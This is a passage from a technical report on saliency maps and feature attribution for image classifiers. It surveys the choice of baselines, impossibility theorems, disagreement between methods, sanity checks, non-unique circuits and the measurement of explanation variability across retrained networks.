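$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c} \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

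The weights on the differences now add up to 1 no matter how confident the model is. A developer who wants to know only why the network chose "greyhound" over "whippet" can explain the difference between those two logits, and $g$ cancels there too.

Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, cite this issue as a reason to use FullGrad, a method that splits a network's output exactly into contributions from the input and from the network's bias terms. But the altered logits also have an exact split, so exactness does not settle which logits to start from. Their network turns its outputs into amounts of evidence without a softmax, so adding the same constant to every output would change its predictions.

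Lerma and Lucas argue that probabilities are the network's real output, because training compares them with the correct answers. This argument is convincing if the goal is to explain a classification. But a logit map still exactly describes one network's internal arithmetic, and may be useful to an engineer tracing that arithmetic.

### What to compare the input with

Integrated gradients is a common remedy for gradients that are near zero because the network's response has levelled off. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar x$ to the actual image $x$:

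$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - \bar x_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is meant to represent the absence of any features, and is often a black image. Suppose the score rises by 5 for each unit of a pixel's brightness, and the pixel's brightness is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its attribution, meaning the contribution to the score that the method assigns it, is $5 \times (0.2 - 0) = 1$ with a black baseline and $5 \times (0.2 - 1) = -4$ with a white one. Both signs are correct, because the pixel raises the score compared with black and lowers it compared with white.

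With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution because $x_j - \bar x_j$ is zero, so the fur of a black dog gets none, however much the network relies on it. The color that zero represents also depends on how pixels are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that do the same thing, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. A baseline of zeros is black for the first and white for the second, so integrated gradients gives different maps. The maps agree when both use a black image as the baseline.

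Experiments have not identified a baseline that works everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) compared a baseline of zeros with one that set every feature to its minimum. The data had been rescaled so that zero was the average. Zeros generally did worse, but both baselines were often close to random guessing on the tasks tested. The researchers concluded that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

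Different methods can also give different scores with the same baseline. For the alarm at (1, 0.9) with a baseline of 0, $a$ is larger than $b$ all along the path, so integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0. The Shapley values are 0.55 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$. Both pairs of scores add up to the full output of 1.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores which add up in this way can be useless for predicting what happens when an input changes. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

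$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one image or a whole distribution. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular family of methods built on Shapley values.

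Suppose a model $f$ has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and that $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. Completeness forces the input's score to be 1, but models with that score can respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, raising the input slightly would raise it further. If the output instead climbs to 2 at an input of 0.8 and then drops to 1, its slope at the actual input is −5, so raising the input slightly would lower it.

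By the general theorem, a model can have any behaviour near $x$ together with any score for the feature. Suppose a user must judge from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. By the theorem, the user's worst-case probability of being correct among models whose output rises, plus the same probability among models whose output falls, is at most 1. A coin toss already achieves this, with a probability of 1/2 in each case.

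The proof requires a family of models rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks satisfy, and a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest. The result does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. It also concerns the worst case, and trained networks might happen to avoid the bad examples.

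They therefore also studied the average case. For the curves $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image tests used small changes to single pixels, so it is less clear how well the methods would judge whole regions.

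Scoring regions may be part of the solution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed. The alarm example shows why grouping might help. If $a$ and $b$ form one group, removing it lowers the output by 1 and adding it raises the output by 1, so the two measures agree.

### How often methods disagree in practice

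In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They mostly counted it as disagreement when the methods' top features differed, or when the methods gave those features a different order or sign. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because they knew that the methods use different scales.

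Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, and their rank correlation was 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Methods may agree more easily when they score larger parts of an image, but the two comparisons also involve different methods. Rank correlation counts every pixel equally, including thousands with tiny scores, so two maps could look more alike than a reader would expect from a correlation of 0.001.

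Random sampling probably explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. The pattern of disagreement fits another explanation. On a table of criminal defendants' records with seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second.

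We would expect this pattern if the methods measured different things. In a linear model where feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ and value $x_j$, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give $w_j$, while the other two methods give $w_j x_j$ for a baseline of zero. If one feature has weight 2 and value 1 and another has weight 1 and value 5, the gradient and SmoothGrad rank the first feature higher and the other two methods rank the second higher, even though the model is fully transparent. Krishna and colleagues suggest another cause, that complex models are harder to approximate and so each method makes different errors. Both causes could contribute.

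They also asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, to compare pairs of explanations for a network trained on the defendants' records. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the network.

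Fourteen participants had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five described no way of resolving it, and two used some measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups into a headline figure of 86%.

### Telling errors from different questions

Some disagreements between saliency maps are a problem, because some maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, researchers still judged saliency methods largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this dependence. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps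 with those of one trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that their correlation with the originals was near zero, a change that someone looking only at absolute values could have missed.

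In a later reply, Yona and Greenfeld argued that whether a method fails the random-weights test depends on the task and on the network's built-in structure (reviewed in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz, 2023). A method that fails on one combination may still be sensitive to the weights on another. A method can also pass the test because its maps change with the weights, yet still produce maps that are a poor guide to what matters.

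Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) report in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations cannot compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, because each contains implicit assumptions. A score may therefore fail to identify the best of the remaining maps. Suppose a map gives both of the alarm's detectors a score of 1. Deleting one detector leaves the output unchanged, so a deletion test marks the map as wrong. Keeping only that detector also gives the full output, so a test that keeps one input marks the map as right. Zhang and colleagues also find that saliency maps reveal too little about a network's accuracy, how classes relate to each other and the effects of modifying an image.

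Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement between methods supports trust only if each method also gives consistent results across related cases, since several methods can agree on a wrong explanation. They also hold that one phenomenon can have several good explanations, depending on the purpose. On that view, disagreement between two maps matters only if both were supposed to answer the same question.

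### A network with nothing left to discover

Even for a single question, several explanations may meet the same standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a study of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a network carries out. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every possible subnetwork.

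They first looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that reproduce the output without the rest of the network, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has many possible algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that both are not, while another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". A candidate algorithm passed if changing its intermediate steps had exactly the same effect as changing the matching units in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed, with a total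 of 159 perfect matches to different sets of units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. It is unknown whether the problem is as severe in large modern models, though Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects it to disappear has to show why.

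The choice between the XOR network's 85 circuits is indeterminate relative to the tests that Méloux and colleagues used, and does not reflect ignorance about the network. Its weights were all known and its subnetworks were few enough to list, so more data or computing power would not have reduced the 85 circuits to one.

But some of the conflict comes from how people describe the results. A circuit passes the test if it is enough by itself to produce the output, just as either detector is enough to sound the alarm. All 85 circuits can be sufficient at once. The claims conflict only if someone calls each circuit *the* mechanism, which the test can't establish. The rival readings of a single unit are harder to reconcile, because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same activations.

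Stricter tests might rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest candidate still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Even if a stricter test left only one candidate, someone would still have to defend the choice of test. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that uniqueness does not matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the model.

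### Fixing the question and its use

Much of the variation between saliency maps disappears once someone says exactly what they want to know and why. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing the model directly. For example, a hospital might worry that its classifier relies on a watermark printed in the corner of its X-rays. A heatmap that is bright in that corner would be weak evidence of this. The hospital could instead measure how much the predicted probability of disease falls when the watermark's pixels take the values of the surrounding background. For one X-ray and one way of filling in the background, this requires running the network only twice.

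Broader questions require more model runs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. They assumed that the model's output can change no faster than its input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach cannot replace a map of a whole photograph.

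A precise question must also suit the explanation's intended use. The hospital could replace the watermark with black pixels instead of ordinary background and get a different number, perhaps because the network has never seen an X-ray with a black rectangle in the corner. Both numbers would be correct, but the one for ordinary background is more relevant if the hospital plans to stop printing watermarks.

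Many people who look at a saliency map have no such plan. A doctor who asks why the model graded a retinal photograph as diseased might be satisfied to learn what would change the grade, what was enough to produce it, or how this eye differs from a healthy one. Chaszczewicz concludes that no current saliency method is reliable for every task, which suggests that the doctor's question needs narrowing before anyone makes the map. Even then, the answer applies to one trained network, and another equally accurate network might yield a different answer.

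## How maps vary between retrained models, and how to measure it

A neural network starts with random weights, called its initialisation, and is then trained on small batches of images in random order. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights but almost the same accuracy. If a saliency map changes a lot between such runs, part of it is due to chance in training.

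### Thirty networks of similar accuracy

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how large this part is. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as golf balls, churches and springer spaniels. All 30 networks classified between 87.4% and 89.1% of the validation images correctly. For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed every network's map of logit gradients, then took the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the 30 scores at each pixel $i$. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole image:

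$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose three networks each score the two pixels of an image. They give the first pixel scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the second pixel scores of −2, 0 and 2. The means are 2 and 0, the variances are 0.67 and 2.67, and the ratio is $2/\sqrt{3.33} \approx 1.1$. The second pixel contributes only noise, although two of the three networks gave it a sizeable score.

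On Imagenette the average ratio was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Thirty maps of pure noise would give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, so the networks' maps did have something in common, but not much. If the training runs are independent, a ratio of $r$ implies that the maps of two networks have a cosine similarity of roughly $r^2/(1+r^2)$. For 0.59 this is 0.26, where 1 would mean that the maps are proportional and 0 that they are unrelated. On one photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted by a single network hardly overlapped with the area highlighted in the mean map. Woerl and colleagues chose that example for its large variation, so the maps of a typical image probably vary less.

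The ratio differed between classes but was not correlated with the quality of the prediction. A slower, more conventional training recipe also gave a ratio below 1 (0.79), so the noise was not specific to one recipe. In a separate test, the ratio was 0.694 for networks with different starting weights and 0.830 for networks with the same ones. Sharing the starting weights helped, but the maps still varied in where they located the important features.

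To see what causes the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained many small networks on pictures of clothing, with 20 copies of each. Wider layers raised the ratio, perhaps because they average over more parallel paths. Extra layers and nonlinear steps lowered it. These features help a network learn complicated patterns, but they also seem to make its gradients less repeatable.

Other saliency methods did not remove the problem. The table gives their ratios on Imagenette for ResNet18 and two deeper networks. DeepLIFT compares an input's effect on the network with that of a baseline input.

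| Method | ResNet18 | VGG19 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 1.37 | 3.17 |

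Top-layer Grad-CAM looks by far the most stable, but part of its lead may come from the formula. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its scores cannot cancel when averaged. Independent random numbers between 0 and 1 at every pixel would have a ratio of 1.73, even though no pixel matters more than another. But Woerl and colleagues also checked four images with a second measure, which compares the structure of two pictures, and found a similar ranking of methods, except that LIME did worse. They also saw less variation by eye in the top-layer Grad-CAM maps, though still enough to suggest different interpretations in some cases.

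A faithful method should give different maps for two networks that rely on different features, so a low ratio doesn't make SHAP a bad method. Guided backpropagation would probably have an excellent ratio, but only because its maps are insensitive to a network's weights. They barely changed when researchers randomised the weights.

### What averaging repairs

Whether the variation is a defect depends on what someone wants to learn. Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a classifier to predict how a tumour will develop from images of tissue, then uses saliency maps to find out which visible features predict the outcome. This researcher wants to learn about tumours rather than the classifier, so variation caused by the network's random starting weights is a defect. Averaging the maps of $n$ independent networks reduces this noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so 30 networks raise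 the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold and 50 networks about 7-fold. For the ResNet18 gradients, 30 networks would raise it from 0.59 to about 3.2.

Averaging does not remove the effects of other arbitrary choices that all 30 networks share, such as the architecture and training settings. It also does not fix weaknesses in the explanation method. For example, if every network's response to a feature has levelled off, the gradients are all close to zero, and so is their mean.

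In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mean map describes the data better than a single network's map. They trained networks to recognise disturbances, such as brief sags and spikes, in synthetic voltage signals, so they knew exactly where each disturbance was. For seven types of disturbance that did not fill most of the signal, they measured the overlap between the highest-scoring positions and the true ones, dividing the number of positions in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.299 for the mean occlusion map of five networks and 0.257 for the map of a single network. The mean map had a higher overlap in all five test splits, but a lower one for two of the seven types. Averaging also reduced the share of the map's total score that lay inside the disturbance, from 17% to 15%.

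If a hospital wants to audit the one network it has installed, however, the maps from the other twenty-nine networks are not evidence about how that network works, because those networks did not grade the patient's photograph. If only the installed network relies on a watermark, a mean map could hide the fault the hospital is looking for.

There is a special case in which the mean map does belong to a real system. Gradients of a sum add up, so

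$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S^{(k)} = \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $S^{(k)}$ is the logit from network $k$. The mean of the gradient maps is therefore the exact gradient map of a system that runs all the networks and averages their logits. This stops being true as soon as the method includes a nonlinear step. If a pixel's gradient is 2 in one network and −2 in another, the mean of the absolute values is 2, but the averaged system has a gradient of 0. As Chen and colleagues point out, the mean of Grad-CAM or LIME maps likewise generally differs from the map of the averaged prediction.

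### The explanation distribution

The mean is only one summary of the maps that different training runs produce. The full set of maps, with their probabilities, is the explanation distribution. To define it, Chen and colleagues write $\tau_x(\theta)$ for the map that a method gives for input $x$ and a network with weights $\theta$. Let $q$ be a probability distribution over weights. The probability that the map belongs to some set $A$ is then

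$$Q_x(A) = q\big(\{\theta : \tau_x(\theta) \in A\}\big)$$

The probability of a certain kind of map is the probability of drawing a network that has such a map. If $A$ contains every map that scores a dog's head above the grass, and 27 of 30 sampled networks have such maps, then $Q_x(A)$ is about 0.9. The mean and standard deviation at each pixel are not enough to calculate this estimate, because it also depends on how the scores for head and grass vary together.

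Some methods, such as LIME with its randomly altered copies of the input, add randomness of their own. Write $\xi$ for these random draws and $R_i = \tau_x(\theta, \xi)_i$ for the score at pixel $i$. Provided that the draws are independent of the weights, the variance of the score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R_i \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{model variability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R_i \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer variability}}$$

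Suppose three equally likely networks have average LIME scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a pixel, and repeated runs on any one of them vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measured as variance, the model variability is 0.06 and the explainer variability is 0.01. Making LIME draw more perturbed copies of the image can bring the explainer variability close to zero, but the model variability will remain. Estimating the two separately requires several LIME runs on each network. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per network, which is enough to estimate only the total variability.

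The same rule can separate the sources of chance in Woerl and colleagues' experiment. Let $m$ be the squared size of the mean map, $B$ the variance due to starting weights, and $W$ the remaining variance, which comes mainly from the order of the batches. When the starting weights vary, the squared ratio is $m/(B+W) = 0.694^2$. When all networks share the same starting weights, the effect of those weights becomes part of the mean map, so the squared ratio is roughly $(m+B)/W = 0.830^2$. Solving the two equations gives $B$ as about an eighth of the total variance. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over many images as if they came from one. It suggests that initialisation alone does not cause most of the "initialization noise", Woerl and colleagues' name for all of the training randomness.

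### How to draw the samples

The definition does not specify which distribution $q$ to use, and this choice determines what the variation means. Chen and colleagues compared three common ways to sample networks.

A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random seeds. Its $q$ is the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces, so the spread of the maps directly shows how a map might have differed in another run. The method assumes that the runs are independent and interchangeable draws, and it takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues used five networks.

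Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Some researchers leave it on after training and treat each random pattern as a different plausible network, so they need to train only one model. Chen and colleagues drew 20 such patterns, with each unit having a 20% chance of being switched off. This method assumes that switching off units in one network produces differences like those between networks that fit the data equally well. The amount of variation also depends on the dropout rate. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation in which the variance of each score is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rate. With the same activations, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would nearly triple the variance without adding any information about the model.

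The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It surrounds the trained weights with a bell-shaped distribution that is narrow in directions where small changes would quickly worsen the fit to the data, and wide elsewhere. This assumes that all plausible networks lie near the trained one, although separate training runs can end up with quite different weights. The version that Chen and colleagues used also treats each weight as independent of the others. The resulting distribution was far too wide for their network, so they narrowed it by multiplying the measured curvature by $1.75 \times 10^{10}$. They chose this factor to make the confidence of the sampled networks match the confidence observed on the validation data, so it may not suit the maps.

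More draws reduce only part of the error. Chen and colleagues bound the error of a mean map by the sum of two terms: the distance between the sampled distribution and the ideal one, and a sampling error. For maps with $N$ scores between 0 and 1 and $S$ draws, the sampling error at every position is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2S}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take a signal of 640 positions, the length in their study, and a probability of 95%. With 20 draws the bound is 0.50, and getting it down to 0.05 would take about 2,000. With five draws it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may be much smaller. Dropout can supply thousands of draws cheaply, but no number of them reduces the distance between dropout's distribution and the ideal one.

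### Uncertainty about the best model's explanation

Retraining can also make an explanation look more certain than it is, because the retrained models can all make the same mistake. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a linear model that has three input features, the first two of which have a correlation of 0.99. In one example, the outcome depended only on the first feature, yet models fitted to different subsamples of the data consistently underestimated its importance. The fitting procedure penalised large weights, which may be the reason. Splitting the weight between two nearly identical features gives almost the same predictions with a smaller penalty, since $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$.

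Marx and colleagues therefore changed the target. They distinguish auditing a trained model from scientific inquiry, which is about the process that generated the data. For scientific inquiry they define the right explanation as that of the best possible model $f^*$, which nobody has. Writing $\phi(f^*)$ for this explanation, they construct a set $C$ from the data such that

$$P\big(\phi(f^*) \in C\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

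With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set should contain the right explanation at least 95% of the time, so it measures explanation uncertainty in the strict sense.

They offer three ways to construct the set. The frequentist method takes every model whose error on the data is close enough to the lowest achievable and finds the most extreme explanations among them. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models before seeing the data. It updates the prior with the data, draws models from the result and takes a central range of their explanations. The conformal method uses simulation. It draws a "true" model from the prior, generates outcomes from it, trains a model on those outcomes and records how far the trained model's explanation is from the true one. The typical size of these errors over many rounds determines the width of the set.

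Marx and colleagues compared the methods on 100 linear problems with known answers, each with 100 examples. The explanations were Shapley values, and the naive method used the spread across refitted models.

| Method | How often the set contained the right value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

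The naive sets were about a quarter as wide as the Bayesian ones and missed the right value half the time. The frequentist sets always contained it, but they were so wide that they would rarely be useful. The Bayesian and conformal methods look best partly because they used the correct prior. When the researchers moved the true models away from the prior's average, the Bayesian sets contained the right value only 75% of the time, while the conformal sets still contained it 99% of the time.

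Choosing a prior is a serious difficulty for neural networks, because their millions of weights have no obvious one. Marx and colleagues applied the conformal method to networks that recognise handwritten digits, using a form of SHAP as the explanation. The range of plausible scores at each pixel narrowed quickly as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 digits, and was negligible at 10,000. They caution that the method's guarantee depends on the chosen prior.

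The approach also requires that the best model's predictions fully determine the explanation. Maps of logit gradients do not meet this requirement, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the maps but not the probabilities. Even knowing the true probabilities for every image would not be enough to identify the right logit map. The remaining variation in these maps is indeterminacy, which more data would not remove.

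### Variance across contrasting questions

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, measure uncertainty without retraining the network. They ask why it predicted one class, such as "bull mastiff", rather than each other class with a probability above 0.00001. They make one map for each of these other classes by backpropagating the network's loss for that class through an ordinary method such as Grad-CAM. The uncertainty map is the rescaled variance of these maps at each pixel. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, Grad-CAM highlighted the dog's face, and the uncertainty map was bright above and below this area, especially at the snout.

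Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the approach on 500 photographs with six networks and four saliency methods, measuring how much each explanation overlapped with its uncertainty map. For the five convolutional networks, the overlap was greater when the prediction was wrong. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, for example, it was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. The Swin Transformer was an exception for two of the four methods. They attribute this to spurious overlap from enlarging a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and for one of the two methods the difference reversed when they counted only brighter pixels. This explanation does not account for the other method, guided backpropagation, which scores individual pixels.

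The results suggest that the uncertainty map carries information about errors, but it is less clear whether the map measures uncertainty about the explanation. The features that distinguish a mastiff from a boxer differ from those that distinguish it from a cat, so the contrasting maps should differ even if we knew everything about the network. Their variance measures how much the answer to "why a bull mastiff?" depends on the unstated alternative. This is closer to what this report calls indeterminacy, and naming the alternative would remove it.

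### Uncertainty about the prediction

Some maps with "uncertainty" in their name are about the model's answer. Jeong and colleagues made two kinds, which show where a prediction lacks evidence and where its evidence conflicts. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. These amounts determine a belief $b_k$ in each class and a remainder $u$, called vacuity:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{E}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{E}, \qquad E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

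With evidence of 6, 5 and 1 for three classes, $E$ is 15, the beliefs are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.07, and the vacuity is 0.20. With no evidence, the vacuity is 1. To make a vacuity map, Jeong and colleagues multiply each class's saliency map by the belief in that class, add up the results and subtract the total from 1. Their other map, which shows dissonance, is bright where the saliency maps of two well-supported classes highlight the same place. For one photograph of a cat, the network's belief was 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog", and the dissonance map was brightest around the face and upper body.

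Both maps come from a single run of a single network. If the same face provides evidence for both cat and dog in that network and in every retrained one, the dissonance is high but the explanation is stable. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that their method spreads one overall estimate across the image. It doesn't measure how much evidence the face would provide alone, which would require running the network on just the face. The overall estimate can also be misleading. A photograph of the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist had a vacuity of only 0.21, although the network had no class for statues.

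The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because researchers can calculate both from the same maps. Schiller and colleagues study methods that ask which pixels cause a model's uncertainty about its prediction. The method they use, from earlier work by Bley and colleagues, runs several sampled networks, explains each prediction, and takes the variance of the scores at each pixel. This is also the usual measure of explanation uncertainty. The justification is that for some methods the scores $e_i$ add up to the prediction $y$, apart from a constant, so that

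$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

But the variances at individual pixels are only the terms with $i = j$. Suppose one network gives two pixels scores of 1 and 0, and an equally likely one gives them 0 and 1. Both predict 1, so there is no uncertainty about the prediction, but they attribute it to different pixels. Each pixel's score has a variance of 0.25, which the negative covariances cancel in the sum.

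In practice, the two uncertainties may still be correlated. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that explanations tended to be less stable for inputs on which sampled models' predictions varied. The correlation was strong across four tabular datasets and also held for photographs of plant leaves. They propose using this variation as a warning, since estimating it may take perhaps 50 model runs, while LIME may need thousands. If an explanation takes 5,000 runs and the developer skips the 30% most uncertain inputs, the total number of runs is $50/5000 + 0.7$, or 71% of the original.

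Woerl and colleagues found no link between the quality of a prediction and the noise in its maps, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. Mikriukov and colleagues disturbed the inputs, for example by adding noise, and compared the explanations before and after. A confident prediction may be a reasonable guide to whether a map will change when a little noise is added to the photograph, but a poor guide to whether it will change after retraining.

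### Checking a stated uncertainty

Suppose a developer reports that a pixel's score lies between 0.3 and 0.7. To check this, someone must first decide what the range is supposed to contain.

If a range is meant to contain the score from another draw of the same method, it is simple to check. Each of five interchangeable networks is equally likely to hold any rank, from lowest score to highest, at a given pixel. The range of any four therefore contains the fifth network's score with probability 3/5. Chen and colleagues found 0.601. Their dropout ranges also contained new draws as often as expected, and their Laplace ranges only slightly less often. By the same reasoning, the range of 30 networks would contain the score of a thirty-first with probability 29/31. On a map with 50,000 pixels, about 3,000 of the new scores would still fall outside.

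Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test shows only that a method can predict its own maps. Dropout maps could vary far less than the maps of retrained networks and still pass. A harder test would use dropout on one network to build the ranges, then count how often the maps of separately trained networks fall inside them. This requires training the ensemble that dropout was meant to avoid, but a developer might need to do so only once for each type of network.

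If the range is supposed to contain the truth about the data, the developer needs to test it on data where that truth is known, such as Marx and colleagues' linear problems. Chen and colleagues' voltage signals also have known answers, but they can be used to check only where a map locates a disturbance, not a range of scores. They also can't be used to tell whether a map is faithful to the network, because a network that recognises a voltage sag from its first few milliseconds may have a faithful map that covers little of the sag.

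Schiller and colleagues made the broadest attempt at evaluation, with eight metrics, though they tested attributions of prediction uncertainty. One metric measures whether removing the highest-scoring features makes the prediction less uncertain, but it does not measure whether an explanation is stable. Another measures whether repeating the whole procedure gives the same variances, which is relevant to both kinds of uncertainty.

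The measured agreement between repeated runs depends on how one compares them. On a table of wine measurements, the variances from repeated runs of LIME with dropout had a cosine similarity of 0.95 but a rank correlation of only 0.13. Variances are never negative, so their cosine similarity tends to be high even when their order is nearly random. Such a method would be little help in identifying the most uncertain feature.

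Schiller and colleagues also created uncertainty deliberately and checked whether the attributions reflected it. When they gave one wine measurement an extreme value, integrated gradients usually moved it up the ranking of uncertain features, and LIME moved it down. When they inverted small patches in images of digits, the altered pixels moved down the ranking with every method tested. A second metric for the same property, based on their mathematical approximation, gave scores that were almost unrelated to the first. They conclude that no single metric is sufficient. Because the metrics disagree, a developer could also make almost any of these methods look good by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

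None of these tests would resolve indeterminacy, because if several maps are equally right, there is no single correct value for a 95% range to contain.

### Fixing the vocabulary before training

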